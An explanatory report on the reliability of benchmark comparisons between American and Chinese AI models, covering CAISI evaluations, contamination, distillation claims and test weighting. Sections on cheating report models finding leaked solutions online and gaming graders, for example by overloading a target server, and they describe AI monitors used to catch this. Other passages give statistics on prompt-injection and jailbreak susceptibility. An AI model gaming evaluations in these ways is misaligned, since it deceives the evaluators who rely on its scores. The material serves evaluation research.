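# How far benchmark comparisons of rival countries' AI systems can be trusted for policy

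## What is being compared, by whom, and for which decisions

Governments judge who is ahead in AI largely by comparing test scores. Testers give American and Chinese models the same tasks and count how many each one solves. They usually report the gap as a percentage or as a capability lag, which is the time between a model's release and the earlier release of a rival's model with the same measured ability.

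In spring 2026 there were three different estimates of how far one Chinese model lagged behind the best American ones. The start-up DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4 Pro, in April (The Next Web, *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*). CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation inside the US standards agency NIST, tested it that month and placed it about 8 months behind the American frontier, meaning the most capable publicly released American models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's own paper, put the lag at 3 to 6 months. By CAISI's reading, the scores DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of only about 2 months.

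DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro scored 90.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions. CAISI got 90 when it reran the questions to check its own set-up, so careless measurement is not the obvious explanation for their different conclusions. But the two organisations mostly ran different tests. Only two of CAISI's nine benchmarks appear among the 22 rows of scores in DeepSeek's main table. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, then about eight months old, while DeepSeek's scores put it near OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both about two months old.

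DeepSeek's figure for its lag is also narrower than it sounds, because it comes from a paragraph on reasoning tests. On those tests, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's researchers did not estimate a lag for agent work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. They wrote that V4 Pro approached the level of Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in their internal evaluation.

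### From a task to a sentence about countries

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-Bench Verified, one of the two benchmarks that both organisations used, consists of real faults in public software projects; CAISI's version has 489 of them. The model receives the project's code and a written description of the fault, and must change the code to fix it. Automatic tests then check whether the repair works, and the score is the share of faults repaired.

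A language model on its own only produces text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps. CAISI used a standard scaffold from Inspect, a testing framework that the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains, and stopped each attempt at 500,000 "weighted" tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and the limit on how many a model may read and write is its token budget. DeepSeek used its own scaffold, with one tool for typing commands and another for editing files, and allowed up to 500 steps.

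On the same benchmark, V4 Pro scored 80.6 per cent in DeepSeek's table and 74 in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 and 79. The Chinese model was therefore level with its American rival in one comparison and five points behind in the other. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompt, scaffold and token budget. That would explain lower scores for all models but not why V4 Pro lost more points than Opus, although with 489 tasks chance alone can move a score by a couple of points.

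Testers also access the Chinese and American models differently. V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers set during training, and run it on their own computers. CAISI ran it on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. The leading American models are closed, so testers normally send questions to them through a cloud service.

Anyone can read a public benchmark, developers included, so a model may have met the answers in training. A held-out benchmark is one whose tasks stay hidden from the public and from developers. CAISI built one, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. It also used a "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen. Together the nine benchmarks form a benchmark suite, and these are the percentages CAISI measured:

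| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32 (estimated from part of the tasks) | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software translation, held-out) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
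| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. Its deficit comes almost entirely from hacking, software and abstract puzzles, and the two benchmarks with hidden tasks are among those where it did worst. This could mean that public tests overstate the model's ability, or only that it is better at mathematics than at programming, and the table isn't enough to tell which.

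A tester who combines nine scores into one number has to decide how much each counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and used a statistical method from school testing to rate each model. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. CAISI then compared the ratings with release dates to calculate a lag. A tester who gave mathematics most of the weight would have found a much smaller gap in the same data.

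The last step turns a statement about models into one about nations. CAISI's chart follows the best publicly released model on each side, so at any date "China" in the chart is one company's product, and unreleased models are left out. Reports that cite the figure tend to omit these qualifications. The Decoder reported the CAISI result under the title *China is falling behind in the AI race*, though the article also points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* says that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead". In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* cited Bloomberg Intelligence for a gap of around 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. In the same article Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the gap at two to three months. Readers have no simple way to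 convert between the percentage and the number of months.

### Who produces the comparisons

Developers publish a table of scores with almost every release, and they choose the tests. DeepSeek's September 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, lists the company's small new model at 74.2 per cent on a programming benchmark, effectively tied with Anthropic's Opus 5 at 74.0 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0.

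CAISI is the main government source of these comparisons. By late November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its most recent comparison, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), repeats the pattern of the DeepSeek case with another Chinese company. Z.ai placed its model's programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In hacking, the closest match was Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the lag there was only four months.

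UK AISI tests advanced models for the British government, and its Inspect software underlies much of CAISI's work. Epoch AI, a research group, collects benchmark results and estimates trends from them. Artificial Analysis, a company, runs its own tests and combines them into the Intelligence Index, the independent measure that The Decoder compared with CAISI's. Stanford University's yearly AI Index report mostly gathers other people's measurements.

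China has state-backed evaluators too. The Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institution, runs the widely used testing platform OpenCompass, according to IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has a test system called FangSheng. CAICT's AI industry report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2025), found leading Chinese language models level with foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning, which it named as one of the main causes of the overall gap. This finding deserves some weight, since a Chinese state institute has little to gain from reporting a Chinese deficit. The favourable half is repeated more readily than the whole finding. China Daily quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, saying that Chinese models are "broadly comparable"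 in basic capabilities, and the quotation leaves out reasoning.

### The American mandate and the first report

The American government's comparisons go back to the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published on 23 July 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contains two instructions to CAISI. Under the first, in a passage on free speech, CAISI is to study Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish evaluations as appropriate. Under the second, which comes much later in a passage on national security, CAISI is to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and its evaluations should include the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The second passage does not mention publication.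 Most people now know CAISI for its public league table of Chinese and American models, which therefore rests on a fairly generous reading of the plan.

The first report came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar work.

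Much of the report concerned security and content rather than ability. When testers hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to process, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

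Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick summed this up in the announcement: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's report was more careful. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes its statement that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that the measurements have known methodological limitations. MeriTalk's own article distorts two figures in repeating them. It presents the 20 per cent gap as general, although the figure applies to software and hacking. It also changes "35 per cent less" for the American model's cost to "35 per cent more" for DeepSeek's, when the correct figure for DeepSeek is about 54 per cent more.

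The cost finding did not last long. By May 2026, CAISI had found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks.

### The decisions at stake

Legislators read these comparisons. The June 2026 *CAISI Letter* from Senator Budd's office credits CAISI with a leading role in publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones. That same month, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

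Export controls on advanced chips are the most prominent policy to which a lag figure seems relevant, because they are meant to deny rivals the computing power behind frontier models. The Action Plan calls for stricter enforcement and for new controls on components of chip-making machines. CAISI is close to these decisions because the Department of Commerce houses both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, and expects the two to work together.

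The US government has also considered restricting Chinese models themselves. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would bar Americans from using their software without a licence. Two security offices considered a public warning about Chinese AI laboratories. In government purchasing, models are judged partly on their output, since the Action Plan calls for agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free of ideological bias.

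Safety rules depend on comparisons less directly. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for national-security risks, including versions with their safeguards reduced or removed (Nextgov/FCW, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). The Action Plan justifies such testing by saying that risks found in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have, which assumes an American lead. The length of that lead determines how long defenders have to prepare, so an eight-month lead gives them four times as long as a two-month lead.

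Chinese institutions have similar hopes for testing. CAICT describes long-running benchmark data as a foundation for industrial policy and gives the comparison of Chinese and foreign models as its example. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that a centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July 2026 to build a national safety benchmark covering 31 risks. The centre wants the benchmark to serve as a standard testing platform for industrial compliance.

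## Contamination: when models have seen the test

DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak results on CAISI's two hidden benchmarks make it easy to suspect contamination, meaning that the model had already been exposed to the public tests or their answers, so its scores on them overstate its ability. Contamination is hard to prove, partly because people use the word for several different things.

The simplest form of contamination occurs when test questions end up in the training data. Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web, where benchmark questions often appear next to their solutions. A model that has memorized these questions can reproduce the answers without being able to work them out, which raises its score on those questions only.

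A developer can also train a model on close imitations of a test, for example thousands of exercises in the same format. The model never sees the test questions, but it does get better at exercises of that kind. Its score is accurate for those exercises but overstates the wider skill, such as programming, that readers take it to represent.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Much of what the weaker model gains is real ability. But if the stronger model has memorised benchmark answers, the weaker one can learn them from its outputs, perhaps without its developer knowing.

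Finally, a model that can use tools may find the answer during the test, on the internet or in a file the testers forgot to remove. CAISI points out that this can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

The effect of contamination on a comparison between countries depends mainly on whether one side has benefited more. Suppose an American model can solve 80 per cent of a benchmark's tasks and a Chinese model 60 per cent. If only the Chinese model has memorised the answers to a random fifth of the tasks, it scores 68 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If both have memorised the same fifth, they score 84 and 68 per cent, a gap of 16 points. Equal contamination therefore keeps the models in the right order but makes the gap look smaller, because the weaker model gains more from memorised answers.

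### Detecting memorised questions

Developers can search their training text for long runs of words that also appear in a test. This catches verbatim copies but misses reworded or translated questions, as well as imitations. Outsiders can rarely run such a search, because developers seldom publish their training text, even when they release a model's weights. Some benchmark files include a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters that lets developers recognise the test and filter it out. This works only if developers do the filtering, and it fails once somebody reposts the questions without the string.

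Outsiders have to test the model itself instead. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave models the first part of a mathematics problem and checked whether they could supply the rest word for word. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with Llama 3.1, a model of similar size from the American company Meta. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly after seeing the first 60 per cent of the text.

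| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MATH-500 is a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, gave the correct final answer to 53.6 per cent of them when shown only the first 60 per cent of each question. Llama managed 2.4 per cent. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 before the 2025 round of AIME, a yearly American school competition. Skill at mathematics should carry over from one year's round to the next, but Qwen could no longer complete the partial questions when they came from the 2025 round.

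However, an older test is not necessarily contaminated. Minerva Math dates from 2022, yet both Qwen models could complete only one of its 272 problems.

The researchers then tested whether memory was raising Qwen's scores. They gave the mathematics version further training by reinforcement learning, which strengthens answers that earn a reward, but they assigned the rewards at random. Qwen's MATH-500 score rose noticeably even though random rewards don't indicate which answers are correct. The same training did little for Llama or harmed it. The team then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps. Random rewards did not reliably improve Qwen's results on these problems, and only accurate rewards did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the random rewards had mostly drawn out answers that Qwen already had in memory.

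None of this means that Qwen can't do mathematics. When the researchers gave correct rewards on the new arithmetic problems, Qwen surpassed the best of 16 attempts by its original version and Llama did not, which they take as a sign that Qwen was better at mathematics. The experiments don't show how many points of Qwen's MATH-500 score came from memory, because Qwen may have memorised problems it could have solved anyway.

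The truncated-question test can wrongly suggest that a model has memorised a problem, or miss that it has. When the team showed Llama the first 80 per cent of each AIME 2025 problem, it completed three of the 30 exactly, although it predates the problems. The last few words of a question are often predictable. A model may also benefit from training on a solution that it cannot reproduce. The test works best on models that a tester can download. Wu and colleagues fed Qwen raw text without the usual chat format, which companies selling access to closed models seldom permit. Memorisation is therefore easier to detect in open-weight models, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

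Comparing scores on old and newly written questions avoids some of these problems, but the two sets have to be equally hard, and new questions stay new only until the next models train on them. The comparison also can't detect training on imitations of test questions. In the arithmetic experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on 700 problems and held back 300 others from the same generator. With correct rewards, performance rose steadily even though no question had leaked. Qwen had become better at long sums, but we can infer little from that about its ability in geometry.

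### American models have memorised answers too

OpenAI created SWE-Bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, in 2024. By February 2026, the company had stopped reporting scores on it and was urging other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.2, had aroused suspicion by solving 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible because their automatic tests check for details that the task descriptions leave out. One task requires a setting called "edit_only" that its description doesn't ask for, yet GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the setting and roughly which version of the software introduced it.

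To find out the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the correct repair for each task and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce it. Another model checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer. All three models reproduced the original human repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Opus reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced such material when given only a task's identification number.

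OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen in training, but it did not estimate how many points this added to their scores, and it did not probe any Chinese model. It had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for the benchmark, and found that memorisation was rarer there and that no model could recite a complete repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit suggested that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones.

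There is good evidence of memorisation in both American and Chinese models, but very little about which have memorised more. Wu and colleagues found much more memorisation in Qwen than in Llama, but these are small models from 2024, with one family from each country. OpenAI examined recent American models but no Chinese ones. Neither team tested leading models from both countries in the same way. SWE-Bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 popular open-source projects, and developers everywhere can train on that code, so there is no obvious reason to expect either country's models to be free of contamination.

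### Finding the answer during the test

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* on a search of CAISI's own test records for models that had solved tasks in unintended ways. They call this cheating, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule. In "solution contamination", a model obtains information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task. Both inflate scores, though grader gaming involves no leaked answer.

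Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, 0.3 per cent of the records contained a solution the model had found online. On SWE-Bench Verified, models looked up a later version of the software in 0.1 per cent of records, and in another 0.2 per cent they passed the tests without properly repairing the software. The rate was highest, at 4.8 per cent, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. Models are supposed to break into a server through a known flaw in that test, but some overloaded the server until it stopped responding. Hamin and Edelman present all these rates as lower bounds.

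Every successful look-up CAISI found came from an OpenAI model. GPT-5 found three answers on Cybench, and o3 found one there and two on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI found no successful look-ups by DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528 or Alibaba's QwQ on Cybench, or by R1-0528 on SWE-Bench Verified. The effect on the SWE-Bench Verified comparison is tiny, since two tasks out of 498 are worth 0.4 of a percentage point. CAISI warns that the counts describe what its tool detected and are not a firm statement about how any model behaves.

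Even so, this kind of contamination helped the American side, most likely because its models were more skilled. On Cybench, every model, Chinese or American, tried to guess an answer at least once, and none succeeded. Looking up an answer takes more skill than guessing. NIST's *Background* describes an experiment by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built versions of common benchmarks that no model can solve honestly, so any pass must come from a shortcut. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. If this holds widely, loopholes bias comparisons in favor of whichever country has the better agents.

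Other testers have measured larger effects than CAISI did. NIST reports that when Scale AI, a testing company, blocked models from reaching Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent, though NIST's summary doesn't give the share of questions affected. The blog moogician describes IQuest-Coder-V1, a programming model whose developers claimed 81.4 per cent on SWE-Bench. Researchers found that the model had copied the answer from the project's change history in 24.4 per cent of its runs. Correcting for this lowered the score by only about five points, to 76.2, so the share of contaminated runs is a poor guide to the size of the error.

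CAISI could not read every record by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that three AI models checked each record against a list of known tricks and gave a confidence score from 1 to 10 for whether it showed cheating. CAISI counted cases averaging at least 5, and people then checked each reported success. The list has an "other" category, but tricks it doesn't describe are harder to spot. NIST found the models more reliable when they had the intended solution, and describes such tools as still "relatively nascent".

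### From SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench

CAISI tested the same models on a public software benchmark and a hidden one, which looks like a direct way to measure contamination. It describes the hidden one, the software-translation test PortBench, as uncontaminated. In the DeepSeek evaluation CAISI recorded these percentages:

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) | Fall in points |
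|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 | 30 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell just as far as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, so the first and last rows alone are not enough to conclude that DeepSeek trained on the public test. If contamination had helped V4 Pro more, it should have done better on the public test than an American model with a similar PortBench score, such as GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro led GPT-5.4 mini by three points on PortBench and one point on SWE-Bench Verified, so there is no sign of an extra advantage on the public test. Both models might still be contaminated to the same degree.

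The July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 adds three more models and standard errors. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's score was 34 points lower on PortBench than on the public test, at 41.7 per cent against 75.3. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 dropped 26 points, from 87.1 to 60.7. The standard errors on the two PortBench scores are 4.5 and 4.0 points, so chance alone could easily explain the difference between the two drops. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, dropped by less than 10 points, from 89.6 to 80.1.

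The most suspicious results in CAISI's figures come from two American models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test but only one point higher on PortBench. Greater exposure to the public tasks would produce that pattern, but so would an improvement in repairing Python code that didn't help with translating software. PortBench's margin of error is also wide enough to hide a real gain of several points. This evidence would not justify accusing Anthropic of cheating, and it would be odd to hold DeepSeek to a different standard.

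Scores can also fall between the two tests for reasons other than contamination. PortBench may be harder, and weaker models' scores would then drop more. The scoring also differs, because PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden checks that a translated program passes.

Faults in the public benchmark may also have narrowed the gaps between models' scores. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 of the 500 tasks, all ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve. They found that 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 tasks, had serious faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. If no model could solve those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be around 84 per cent. GPT-5.5, at 81 per cent, would be close to that limit and have little room to show its lead over V4 Pro. That could explain why the four models in the table are only eight points apart on SWE-Bench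 Verified but 37 points apart on PortBench.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored above that rough ceiling. They could have memorised repairs or correctly guessed requirements that the task descriptions leave out. CAISI's version also contains only 489 tasks, and removing 11 faulty ones would raise the ceiling by about two points. Either way, small differences between top models on this benchmark now mean very little. GPT-5.5's 34-point lead on PortBench is better evidence that V4 Pro trails it in software work, though it is not evidence that DeepSeek trained on the test.

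### Kimi K3 and the charge of distillation

The most serious recent accusation against a Chinese developer concerns distillation. The start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind comparisons run by the evaluator Arena preferred Kimi K3's front-end code, which produces the part of a website or app that users see, to that of every leading American model, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

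Within about a week, the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration did not condemn the technique itself. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, said that "legitimate" distillation, which produces smaller and more efficient models, plays a vital role in open innovation. Anthropic takes a similar view, and its head of threat research has said the company uses distillation to improve its own models. The White House and Anthropic object to distillation done covertly and without permission.

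华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, publicly disputed the accusation. Xia argued that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, more than five weeks before K3. That is still very little time to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but it could be enough for a late round of training on another model's answers. Xia's argument also doesn't rule out distillation from earlier Claude models.

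Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, China's commerce ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and claimed, without offering evidence, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

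Some evidence had been public since February. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, which it said had used hundreds of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had matched technical data from the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published further allegations in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The figures had grown to more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

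林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment on the September allegations and that DeepSeek did not answer an enquiry made outside office hours. Anthropic competes with both companies, and outsiders cannot easily check its case because it holds the records. Still, the detail makes it likely that Moonshot collected Claude's answers on a large scale. The evidence that K3 owes its ability to Fable is weaker.

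K3's ability is real even if the whole accusation is true. Whatever a model learns through distillation is stored in its own weights, and anyone who downloads K3 can use it. Where the ability came from makes no difference to an official worried about what hackers could do with the model. The Arena result also suggests that the ability is real, because a memorised benchmark answer is little help with a request that a developer has just made up. But that result covers only one kind of programming, and people may prefer code for its appearance.

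Distillation would matter more to a judgement about China's independent research. A developer that learns from American models can stay close behind them without being able to overtake them, and might fall back if it lost access. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* uses this reasoning to argue that closing off distillation and access to chips would slow Chinese developers. Estimating the slowdown would require knowing how much of K3's performance came from Claude's answers, and neither the White House nor Anthropic has given a figure.

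Whether distillation has inflated K3's benchmark scores is a separate question. OpenAI's probe showed that Opus 4.5 could recite fixes from SWE-Bench Verified, so a model trained on Opus's answers to similar tasks might learn some of those fixes too. If K3 had done so, it would score higher on public tests than on hidden ones of equal difficulty. Equal scores on both would mean that it had acquired general ability.

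The September allegations also raise a risk unrelated to training, that testers may receive another model's answers. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude, mostly to Opus models, and passed the answers off as Kimi's. As 林 notes, anyone judging Kimi by such an answer is partly judging Claude. Neither Chinese-language report mentions a benchmark run among the forwarded requests, but a tester who uses a developer's online service has no simple way to rule out forwarding. CAISI avoided this risk with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the downloaded models itself.

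## How the choice of tests and rival models moves the result

Even if no model had seen a test question, the gap between two models would still depend on which questions the tester asked. CAISI published all nine of its scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table compares them with the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in that evaluation, to show how much the gap varies by test.

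| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 (estimated) | 39 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
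| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 96 | 3 |

The average gap ranges from about 3 to 39 points, depending on how much weight each test gets. CAISI did not publish the averages below, which are calculated from its rounded scores. The last column gives the same calculation for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and a minus sign means V4 Pro was ahead.

| Weighting | GPT-5.5's lead | Opus 4.6's lead |
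|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics only (five tests) | 3.4 | −1.8 |
| All nine tests equally | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| All five fields equally | 20 | 7.7 |
| Hacking only | 39 | 14 |

None of these weightings is wrong. A school looking for a mathematics tutor could reasonably use the first row, and an agency worried about cyberattacks could use the last. The plain average counts mathematics three times and hacking once only because CAISI has three mathematics tests and one hacking test. Weighting by field, as CAISI does, avoids this, but then a single set of abstract puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, counts as much as all of science. When CAISI assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, its results table no longer included ARC-AGI-2. Leaving that test out of the comparison between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro would cut GPT-5.5's lead from 20 points to about 17.

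Comparisons between two particular models, such as the best American and the best Chinese model, are especially sensitive to the mix of questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers assembled sets of 1,000 questions in four different ways and repeated the process 100 times. Changing the mix could reverse the order of individual pairs of models even when the broad order of the leaderboard stayed the same.

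In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and ranked them under three sets of weights, for general, professional and reasoning work. They report that ranks shifted by 11.4 places between the weightings, compared with about 5 on older benchmarks. That is a modest shift in a list of 304, but it matters at the top, where a model could fall from 8th to 32nd when professional tasks counted for more.

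### Easy tests and hard ones

GPT-5.5's lead is six points or less on all five science and mathematics tests. One reason is saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are close to the highest observed and differ by no more than chance could explain. They found that nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks were saturated.

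Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the test can no longer separate the leaders. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the error as if a test of *n* questions had only √*n*. For the five models listed in CAISI's July report, which include V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the formula gives about 0.95 for the PUMaC mathematics test and 0.003 for CTF-Archive-Diamond.

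The July report also gives standard errors. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96.4 per cent on PUMaC, with a standard error of 1.3 points. On FrontierScience the gap before rounding was 5.5 points, with a standard error of about 4, so chance could account for it. On PortBench the gap was 34 points, with a standard error of about 6, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

A gap of a few points near the top of the scale can still matter. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5.5 got 4.5 per cent of the questions wrong and V4 Pro got 9.6 per cent wrong, so V4 Pro made about twice as many mistakes although their scores were only about five points apart.

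Agent tasks have the opposite effect, because small differences accumulate over many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 97 per cent. On a task of 30 steps that must all go right, the first succeeds 74 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. That 34-point gap matters to someone who wants to hand over whole projects, while someone who checks every step will mostly notice the two-point gap. Real agents can often spot and undo their mistakes, so the effect is probably milder than in this example.

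The people who build a test also decide how hard it is. CAISI made CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking challenges. The gap will be widest on challenges slightly too hard for V4 Pro but not for GPT-5.5, and easier or much harder ones would shrink it. V4 Pro's 32 per cent is an estimate, which makes the largest gap in the table one of the less certain, but at 39 points the gap would remain even if the estimate were off by a wide margin.

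A test can saturate, meaning it no longer separates the best models, even if it is kept secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age predicted saturation much better than whether it was public or private. Public benchmarks saturated no faster than private ones, though only four of the 60 they studied were private, too few to settle the matter.

### What the two suites leave out

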